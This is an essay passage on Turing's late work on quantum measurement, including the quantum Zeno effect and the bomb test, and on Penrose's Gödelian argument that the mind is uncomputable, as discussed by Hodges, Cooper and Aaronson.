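Turing also had a slogan, "Description must be non-linear, prediction must be linear." U is linear, which means that if we know how A and B each evolve, we can add the results in the right proportions to find how any combination of the two evolves. This is why U alone leaves a measuring device with amplitudes for both readings. A theory in which the device really ends up with one reading therefore needs something more, possibly a non-linear law. Hodges thinks Turing meant an essentially new theory of this sort. The slogan is consistent with that interpretation, but Turing left no equations that would confirm it.

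### The Turing Paradox

Gandy considered another of Turing's ideas slightly more serious and called it "the Turing Paradox". According to standard quantum theory, measuring a system often enough stops it from changing.

Suppose an atom starts in state A and would change completely into state B in one second if nobody measured it. After t seconds, its amplitude for A is cos(πt/2) and its amplitude for B is sin(πt/2). The chance of finding it in A is therefore cos²(πt/2), which falls from 1 to 0 over the second.

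Now divide the second into N equal parts and measure the atom at the end of each. At the first measurement, the chance of finding it in A is cos²(π/2N). If we do find it there, reduction returns its amplitudes to 1 and 0, and its progress towards B starts again from nothing. The same chance applies at every later measurement, so the chance of finding the atom in A all N times is

[cos²(π/2N)]^N

| Measurements in one second | Chance of finding A every time |
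|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | about 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.976 |

The chance approaches 1 because change begins so slowly. When N is large, the chance of finding B at any one measurement is about (π/2N)², or 2.47/N², so the total chance of a change over N measurements is about 2.47/N. Wunderlich and Balzer give the general rule in *Evolution of an Atom Impeded by Measurement*. The probability of a transition grows at first as the square of the time, so N measurements over a time T give a total probability proportional to T²/N. If the probability grew in proportion to the time instead, ten times as many measurements would each have a tenth of the chance of finding a change, and measuring more often would make no difference.

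Turing and Gandy put the paradox to one or two theoretical physicists, who "rather pooh-poohed it", saying that continual observation is impossible. This reply is weak, since a hundred separate measurements are enough to keep the atom in A about 98 times out of 100. Gandy complained that the standard textbooks did not rule out continual observation, and concluded that the paradox exposed an inadequacy in the theory as physicists usually presented it. He had a point, because if the number of measurements affects what an atom does, it matters a good deal that the theory doesn't define a measurement.

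### The quantum Zeno effect

The effect got its present name from a 1977 article by Baidyanath Misra and George Sudarshan. According to Wikipedia's *Quantum Zeno effect*, they compared it with Zeno's arrow paradox, which holds that an arrow cannot move because it does not move at any single instant. Physics World credits both Turing and von Neumann with hinting at the effect in the 1950s. The effect does not require a conscious observer, because the absorption of a particle can serve as the measurement.

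In 1990 Itano, Heinzen, Bollinger and Wineland tested the effect at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in Boulder, Colorado. *Perspectives on the quantum Zeno paradox* describes the procedure. They held about 5,000 beryllium ions in a trap and put them all into the lower of two energy levels, level 1. They then applied a radio-frequency field just long enough to drive the ions to the upper level, level 2. This took 256 milliseconds, according to *Measurement quantum mechanics and experiments on quantum Zeno effect*, during which they fired up to several dozen laser pulses, each lasting 2.4 milliseconds. The laser made ions in level 1 glow and left those in level 2 dark, so each pulse acted as a measurement.

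Itano's group counted the ions in level 2 only at the end, without using the results of the separate pulses. An ion could therefore change level and change back, which makes the formula slightly different from the one for Turing's case. With n ideal measurements, the proportion in level 2 at the end should be ½[1 − cosⁿ(π/n)], which is 1 for one measurement, 0.5 for two, 0.375 for four and about 0.23 for eight. In the experiment, the proportion did fall as the number of pulses rose. When the ions started in level 2, the pulses kept them there too, even though ions in that level gave off no light, so the absence of a signal also worked as a measurement.

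Critics questioned whether reduction had anything to do with the result. If the ions and the laser light are treated as a single system, the smooth rule U alone also predicts that the pulses slow the change. *The Quantum Zeno Effect* (2012) nevertheless accepts the experiment as a real demonstration, because the usual rule for reduction also predicted the outcome. Both views are reasonable. The experiment confirmed Turing's prediction about frequent measurement but could not show whether reduction is a physical event or just a convenient way to calculate.

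Experimenters later found the effect in light, in single trapped ions and in superconducting circuits. *Tutorial* (2025) reports that they now use it to detect and correct errors in quantum devices as they run. It also describes an opposite, "anti-Zeno" effect, in which measurements speed up a change, as often happens under realistic conditions. Gandy's summary, that continual observation prevents motion, therefore holds only if the measurements come early enough, while the change is still slow. *Quantum Zeno Effect in the Spatial Evolution of a Single Atom* (2025) examines the effect on motion in the ordinary sense.

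### Did Turing want to make reduction predictable?

Hodges connects Turing's radio talk with his physics of 1953–54. In the talk, Turing had said that a computer could imitate the brain only if the brain was predictable. The unitary evolution of a quantum state (U) is predictable, so any unpredictability from quantum theory must come from the state's reduction on measurement (R), which is the subject of Turing's paradox. Hodges concludes that Turing was probably trying to make quantum mechanics fully predictable, which would have closed the gap in his argument about the brain.

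Turing also said in the talk that a roulette wheel or a supply of radium "may perhaps be predictable", though nobody knew how to predict them. He evidently did not regard the randomness of quantum events as settled, so he might well have looked for a law behind it.

The evidence for the motive is still thin. As Hodges acknowledged in 2007, Turing attributed the objection to Eddington, presented it as almost fanciful and gave no view of his own. In the same talk, Turing said the wisest objection to an electronic brain was a different one, that nobody yet knew how to program it. The passages Hodges quotes from Gandy's letter don't mention brains or computers. Turing had also been curious about quantum theory since his schooldays, long before he argued that a computer could imitate a brain. The paradox is a consequence of the existing theory and doesn't point to any particular replacement.

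A predictable theory would not necessarily have been computable. A law could fix the result of every measurement in a way that no Turing machine could work out, and Penrose thinks reduction follows such a law. In his 2007 paper, Hodges still thought it most probable that Turing hoped to close the gap, but added that "we cannot tell". This later wording is better because the documents show that Turing was working on reduction, but not that he was doing so for the sake of his theory of the mind.

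### Quantum computing and the bomb test

In Lausanne, Hodges also suggested that Turing might have developed quantum computing, which Richard Feynman, David Deutsch and others began in the 1980s. Turing certainly knew both computing and quantum mechanics, but his 1948 report on machines mentions the speed of light as a limit on computers and doesn't mention quantum mechanics. The suggestion also fits awkwardly with his last work, because quantum computers get their power mainly from U (unitary evolution), and Turing was interested in R (the reduction of the quantum state on measurement).

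Quantum computers cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. A quantum computer with n two-state parts has 2ⁿ amplitudes, and each step of a program changes them by a known rule. An ordinary computer can store the amplitudes to any accuracy we like, apply the same rules, and calculate the probability of every final result. The probabilities are therefore computable, though the calculation can be hopelessly slow, since 50 parts have about 10¹⁵ amplitudes and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

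Arrighi and Dowek write in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (2011) that quantum computation "shatters complexity theory, but is innocuous to computability theory". They add, however, that several researchers have shown that quantum theory as it stands could permit uncomputable processes. For example, the basic theory allows steps with uncomputable numbers in their rules. Arrighi and Dowek therefore follow Gandy's approach and ask which further assumptions about physics would exclude such cases.

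Hodges turned to a thought experiment closer to Turing's interests, which Avshalom Elitzur and Lev Vaidman published in 1993. Suppose some bombs have triggers so sensitive that a single photon, a particle of light, sets them off. Others are duds, and photons pass their triggers without effect. We want to find a working bomb without exploding it. This seems impossible in ordinary physics, since the only test is to try the trigger.

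A single photon meets a half-silvered mirror, which gives it equal probabilities of taking two paths. The bomb's trigger lies on one of them. The paths meet at a second half-silvered mirror, with a detector on each side. If the bomb is a dud, nothing measures which path the photon takes. With the mirrors suitably set, the amplitudes from the two paths then cancel at the second detector, so the photon always reaches the first.

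A live bomb measures the photon's path. Half the time it detects the photon and explodes. Otherwise reduction puts the photon entirely on the other path, so there is no interference at the second mirror, and each detector clicks with an overall probability of ¼. If the second detector clicks, the bomb must be live, even though the photon never touched it. If the first one clicks, we have learnt nothing and can try again. Repeating the test identifies a third of the live bombs without exploding them.

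Physicists later improved on these odds using the effect Turing had noticed. They let the photon pass from the safe path to the dangerous one in N small steps, instead of dividing it equally between the paths at once. If the bomb is a dud, the photon completes the crossing. A live bomb acts as a detector at every step and so keeps returning the photon to the safe path, with the probabilities in the table above. With a hundred steps, we would identify a live bomb 97.6 per cent of the time and set it off the other 2.4 per cent.

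Hodges pointed out that the logic of the bomb test was available to von Neumann in 1932, although testing it had to wait for better mirrors and single-photon detectors. He thought the bomb test would have fascinated Turing, but granted that such experiments do not explain when, how or even whether reduction happens, which he believed was probably what Turing was trying to find out.

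## Hodges on Turing, Penrose and the uncomputable mind

If Turing wanted a theory that predicts the result of every measurement, he was moving away from Penrose's view that no computer could work out those results. In his Lausanne notes, Hodges called Turing's probable aim "in a sense the opposite of Penrose's view". But he also saw common ground between them, because both took Gödel's theorem and quantum mechanics seriously when they discussed the brain.

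### Penrose's argument

Penrose set out his argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and again, at greater length, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It has six steps:

1. Suppose mathematicians judge what is true by following an algorithm that they know to be sound, meaning that it never endorses a falsehood.
2. They can then see the truth of a statement that the algorithm cannot establish.
3. So they are not following a known sound algorithm. No other kind of algorithm could plausibly account for their understanding, so understanding is not computable.
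4. Understanding depends on the brain, which is a physical object.
5. So some physical law is uncomputable.
6. Unitary evolution is computable, and physics has no proper law for reduction. The uncomputable law is therefore most likely to be found there.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas had already used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines. In a reply to critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose (1996) recalled that he came to the idea as a research student in Cambridge in 1952–53, when he sat in on a course in logic. Until then he had been close to thinking that the mind is a computer.

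The second step is ordinary mathematics, a variation on Turing's diagonal argument of 1936. All the computations that take a whole number as input can be numbered, and C_q(n) denotes computation q applied to the number n. Let A be a sound algorithm for recognising computations that never halt, meaning that A, given q and n, halts only if C_q(n) never halts.

If A is given the same number twice, A(n, n) is a computation on a single number, so it must be somewhere in the list, say at position k. Then A(n, n) is the same computation as C_k(n) for every n, so A(k, k) is the same as C_k(k). If C_k(k) halted, A(k, k) would halt too, and since A is sound, C_k(k) would never halt. This is a contradiction, so C_k(k) never halts. A cannot establish this, because it could do so only by halting. We have worked it out ourselves, assuming only that A is sound.

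### Do mathematicians know that their methods are sound?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that this proves only that if A is sound, then C_k(k) never halts. A machine can prove that too. To do better than the machine, the mathematician has to know that A is sound, and for a very complicated algorithm there may be no way to know this. Wright (1995), in *Intuitionists Are Not (Turing) Machines*, thinks that an intuitionist, who does not separate mathematical truth from provability, can answer this objection directly.

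Penrose answers that anyone who relies on a set of rules for proofs already believes the rules are sound, so they have as much reason to accept the extra statement as to accept any theorem the rules produce. This is convincing for the usual axioms of arithmetic, but less so for a complete list of the methods mathematicians could ever accept. Nobody has seen such a list, and good mathematicians have trusted axioms that turned out to be inconsistent, as Gottlob Frege did in his attempt at a formal theory of sets.

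Turing gave a simpler reply in a 1947 lecture, which Hodges quotes in his encyclopedia entry: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorem limits only machines that never give a wrong answer. Mathematicians make mistakes, so Turing thought it "fair play" to let machines make them too.

Martin Davis, who endorses this reply, gives the impression that Penrose was unaware of it. Hodges corrects this impression in the references to his Hamburg talk, noting that Penrose argues against the reply at length. Penrose accepts that mathematicians make mistakes, but says they can correct them by an ideal standard of proof. He asks how they could recognise that standard if they were only computing.

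Correcting mistakes does not require anything uncomputable, however. A machine that has to say whether a program will halt can answer "no" at once, run the program, and change its answer to "yes" if the program stops. It ends up with the right answer for every program, but it can never confirm that a "no" is final. Penrose's argument requires mathematicians to be able to confirm this, at least in principle, and their correcting mistakes does not show that they can.

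### Could the algorithm be unknowable?

Perhaps mathematicians follow a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound. Gödel could not rule this out, and Penrose grants that it is logically possible. He finds it far-fetched because such an algorithm would have to settle questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and being good at those questions did not help our ancestors survive. He thinks evolution favoured a general ability to understand. But a computable general ability to reason would have been just as useful, and people could have applied it to set theory much later.

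Penrose also considers a robot mathematician produced by training. The finished program might be too complicated for anyone to follow, but its makers would know the training procedure, and he applies the Gödel argument to that procedure.

Aaronson applies the argument to Penrose himself. If Penrose's brain has a finite description, we could construct a mathematical version of "Penrose will never affirm this statement". Penrose could not affirm it without contradicting himself, though another person or a computer easily could. Penrose had objected to similar sentences in 1996, saying that his argument is about the methods all mathematicians share, not one person's private algorithm. This correction is fair, but a shared algorithm is harder to identify, so it is also harder to know that it is sound.

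*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a newer argument. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) found it much more interesting than the first. A mathematician supposes, without knowing whether it is true, that a formal system F captures all her methods of proof. She trusts her methods, so she infers that F would be sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption that F captures her methods, would then be sound too, and its Gödel statement would be true but unprovable in F′. But she has derived that statement from the assumption that F′ contains, using methods that F is supposed to capture, so F′ should be able to prove it. This contradiction means that F does not capture her methods.

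Chalmers blames the contradiction on her belief that her own methods are sound, which he thinks would cause trouble whether or not she was a machine. Penrose replies that the contradiction disappears if she makes claims only about whether particular computations halt. He imagines a system that is not a computer and always gets these questions right. It can trust itself without contradiction, because the statement about itself that would cause trouble is not a claim of this kind. But the example does not show that human mathematicians have good enough reason to trust themselves in this way. Gödel's theorem is also compatible with minds being machines that cannot establish their own consistency.

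### From the mind to physics

Gödel also believed that the mind can do more than any machine, but as Hodges pointed out in Hamburg, Gödel did not share Penrose's insistence that the mind has a physical basis. Because Penrose insists on a physical basis, he has to find something uncomputable in physics.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a person produces only a finite amount of speech and writing in a lifetime, so some program could produce the same output. Penrose replied that some program could also reproduce any finite record of the planets' positions, yet we still draw conclusions about the laws of motion from it. If a well-tested theory turned out to be uncomputable, we would have good reason to think that nature is too. Penrose is right, but he admits that no one has discovered such a theory yet.

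The physical theory Penrose needs would have to be very strange, because the diagonal argument works against oracle machines as well as ordinary ones. If mathematicians can always see truths that a system they trust cannot prove, their brains are not oracle machines either. Penrose accepts this and extends it to a long series of ever stronger oracles, so a physical law that made the halting problem solvable would be far from enough for him. This also separates his view from Copeland's, and Hodges remarked in Hamburg that Turing's oracle could not be the physical effect that Penrose needs.

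### Gravity and the collapse of quantum states

Penrose's proposal about reduction does not depend on Gödel's theorem. In Einstein's theory of gravity, mass curves space and time. If an object has quantum amplitudes for being in two places, there must also be amplitudes for two different shapes of space-time. Penrose thinks that this combination is unstable and soon turns into one alternative or the other, whether or not anyone is observing. He calls this objective reduction. The combination lasts for a time of roughly

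τ ≈ ħ/E

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For a ball of mass m and radius R in two well-separated places, E is about Gm²/R, where G is the gravitational constant. The mass of a water droplet grows as the cube of its radius, so E grows as the fifth power, and larger droplets collapse much faster:

| Radius of droplet | Approximate time before collapse |
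|---|---|
| 0.1 micrometres | 2 hours |
| 1 micrometre | a tenth of a second |
| 10 micrometres | a millionth of a second |

This would explain why atoms can have amplitudes for two states at once while the pointer on a measuring device always shows a single reading.

Nothing in the formula is uncomputable. The physicist Lajos Diósi had proposed a very similar model in 1989, in which chance alone decides the outcome. Penrose expects the choice of outcome to be uncomputable, but describes his reasons as "far from conclusive". According to Aaronson, the best evidence Penrose offers is a theorem that no algorithm can decide whether two four-dimensional spaces have the same topology, and a speculation that this might matter in a quantum theory of gravity.

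Physicists can test for the collapse without knowing whether it is computable. In Diósi's model, collapses jostle particles at random, which makes charged particles give off faint radiation. In 2020 a team that included Diósi, Sandro Donadi and Catalina Curceanu reported a search for this radiation with a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain in Italy. The model predicts less radiation the more widely the mass of each nucleus is spread out. Penrose's way of calculating the spread gives about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres for the germanium crystal, but the team saw so little radiation that the spread would have to be at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. This rules out the simplest version of the model, but not a collapse that leaves particles undisturbed and so produces no radiation.

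Even if the collapse is real, the brain would have to make use of it. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the brain does this in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The proteins in thousands of neurons would have to share a single quantum state until it collapsed, and the result would then change the strength of the connections between the neurons.

Aaronson, citing calculations by the physicist Max Tegmark, sees almost no chance that such states could last long enough in the warm, wet brain to affect thought. Microtubules are also common in other kinds of cell, so critics asked why the liver isn't conscious. Penrose answered that microtubules in neurons are parallel and mostly stable, while those in most other cells spread out from a centre and continually grow and shrink. He conceded that keeping so many microtubules in one quantum state would be an "extraordinary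 challenge", but maintained that nature must have managed it somehow. His confidence comes largely from the Gödel argument, so anyone who rejects that argument has little reason to share it.

### Turing on intuition

Turing once wrote about mathematical insight in terms closer to Penrose's. His 1939 paper described mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition, which includes seeing that a Gödel statement is true, and ingenuity, which is the kind of thing a clever program could supply.

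Turing wanted to confine intuition to one kind of step, so he started with a formal system, added the statement that it is consistent, did the same to the enlarged system, and continued beyond all the finite stages into infinite ones. According to *The Incomputable Alan Turing* (Cooper, 2012), by Hodges's later co-editor, this gave Turing proofs of every true statement that a particular computation never halts, the kind of statement Penrose's argument uses.

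However, the infinite stages need names, and recognising a valid name takes intuition. In Turing's proof, the name of the stage that settles a question in effect encodes the answer, so anyone who can recognise the right name already knows the answer. Turing wrote that he had eliminated "not intuition but ingenuity". He did not suggest what the brain might be doing when a mathematician has an intuition, and Hodges notes that the word "brain" does not appear in Turing's writing of this period.

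By the end of the war Turing was convinced that computable processes could account for everything the mind does. In his biography of Turing, Hodges dated this conviction to 1936, when Turing finished his paper on the universal machine. Hodges later moved the date to about 1941. He explained in Hamburg that Turing was then in charge of the attack on naval Enigma, where mechanical methods were outdoing human guesswork and judgement, and that Turing began to talk to his colleagues about machines that might learn.

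The later date fits the 1939 paper better, because Turing accepts intuition there without criticism. But that date is an inference from his circumstances, and there is some evidence against it. Cooper quotes a passage from the biography about a 1937 conversation in which Turing seemed to have long been happy with Bertrand Russell's view that the world is mechanistic at some level. Turing could have believed this about the brain and still studied intuition as a problem in logic, so the 1939 paper is not a reliable guide to what he thought about brains.

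After the war, Turing returned repeatedly to Gödel's theorem. In his 1946 plan for a computer, he wrote that a machine might play good chess if it could "display intelligence at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes". Hodges reads this as an early form of the argument Turing spelled out in 1947. In 1948 Turing wrote about "initiative" where he had once written about "intuition". Both words describe what the mind does when it follows no obvious rule, but he now thought a suitably trained computer could do the same.

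Hodges finds Turing less sure of himself in the 1951 radio talk, where he discussed Gödel's theorem again but put less weight on mistakes as the answer. In 1954, Turing ended a popular article on unsolvable problems by writing that such results go some way towards showing "the inadequacy of 'reason' unsupported by common sense". Hodges thinks this conclusion is rather lame, and suspects that Turing was never completely sure he had dealt with the problem.

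Copeland and Cooper both take "common sense" here to mean intuition. They may be right, but Turing did not say that a machine could never acquire common sense, and he had spent years suggesting ways to educate one. His remark is about the limits of formal reasoning, and someone on either side of the argument about brains could have made it.

### What Hodges claims

In the Lausanne notes, Hodges claims that Turing and Penrose both thought we must resolve the questions raised by Gödel's theorem and quantum mechanics to get a satisfactory theory of minds and machines. In his encyclopedia entry, he adds that most scientists give the question about quantum mechanics little importance. Hodges does not say that Turing would have come to agree with Penrose. In Hamburg, he thought it unlikely that Turing was being drawn towards an uncomputable quantum mechanics, and he pointed out that Turing, unlike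 Penrose, never connected Gödel's theorem with quantum theory.

Hodges is more sympathetic to Penrose than most scientists are. He told his Hamburg audience that Penrose's views are widely regarded as absurd, "though not by me". This is far from saying that Penrose is right, and Hodges acknowledges that many people dispute whether the mind really sees the truth of Gödel statements.

The comparison is well supported for Gödel's theorem, which Turing discussed in one form or another from 1938 to 1954. It is weaker for quantum mechanics, which Turing connected with the computability of the brain in only one sentence. He said in the radio talk that people could "quite reasonably" challenge the assumptions behind his argument, which is milder than saying we must settle them first.

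### Cooper's Turing and Aaronson's alternative

Cooper gives the uncomputable a much larger place in Turing's thought. He believes that the 1939 paper provided the framework for everything Turing later wrote about the mind, and that Turing never implied that an unaided Turing machine could model the mind. He points to Turing's 1947 remark that a machine must have contact with human beings to adapt to their standards. Cooper's friend, the logician Piergiorgio Odifreddi, suggested that the oracle could represent this kind of human help. But Cooper does not side with Copeland on hypercomputation, and says that it takes "a truly creative reading" of the 1939 paper to find it there. He calls Penrose's speculations "brave but flawed".

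Cooper is right that Turing never lost interest in what machines cannot do. But if a finite computer could imitate the brain, as Turing argued in 1950, it is hard to see what essential role the uncomputable would play. The remark about human contact does little to resolve this, since a machine that learns from people gains something uncomputable only if the people already have it.

Cooper also quotes the printed version of Hodges's essay, where Hodges calls reduction the "unpredictable element" that quantum computing has not seriously used. Cooper regards reduction as the most promising place in quantum theory to look for something uncomputable, but in the quoted passage Hodges says only that it is unpredictable, which could simply mean random.

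Like Penrose, Aaronson believes that physics may be relevant to understanding the mind, and he jokes that some readers might call his view "Penrose lite". But his view doesn't rely on the Gödel argument, uncomputable laws, a new theory of reduction or any special role for microtubules. He thinks the Gödel argument shows only that if you know an AI's program, you can expose it as an automaton, which you can do more simply by checking that its answers match the program's predictions. For him, the important question is whether anyone else could learn the program that a brain follows.

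Aaronson suggests that some quantum states left over from the early universe may be so uncertain that nobody could assign probabilities to them. If the brain amplifies their effects, no outside observer could predict a person's choices, even statistically, although the laws of physics would all be computable. A computer could still pass Turing's test, but copying a particular person might be impossible. Aaronson is sceptical of the idea, and says it would be wrong if people turned out to be as predictable as computers with random-number generators.

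He connects it with a postcard Turing sent Gandy in March 1954, which includes the lines "Science is a Differential Equation. Religion is a Boundary Condition". A differential equation describes how things change, and a boundary condition can specify how they start. Aaronson likewise looks for freedom in how the universe began and leaves its laws mechanical. Two lines on a postcard are too little evidence to show that Turing had this in mind. But Aaronson's question is closer than Penrose's to the one in the radio talk, where Turing asked whether anyone could predict a brain and did not mention uncomputable laws.
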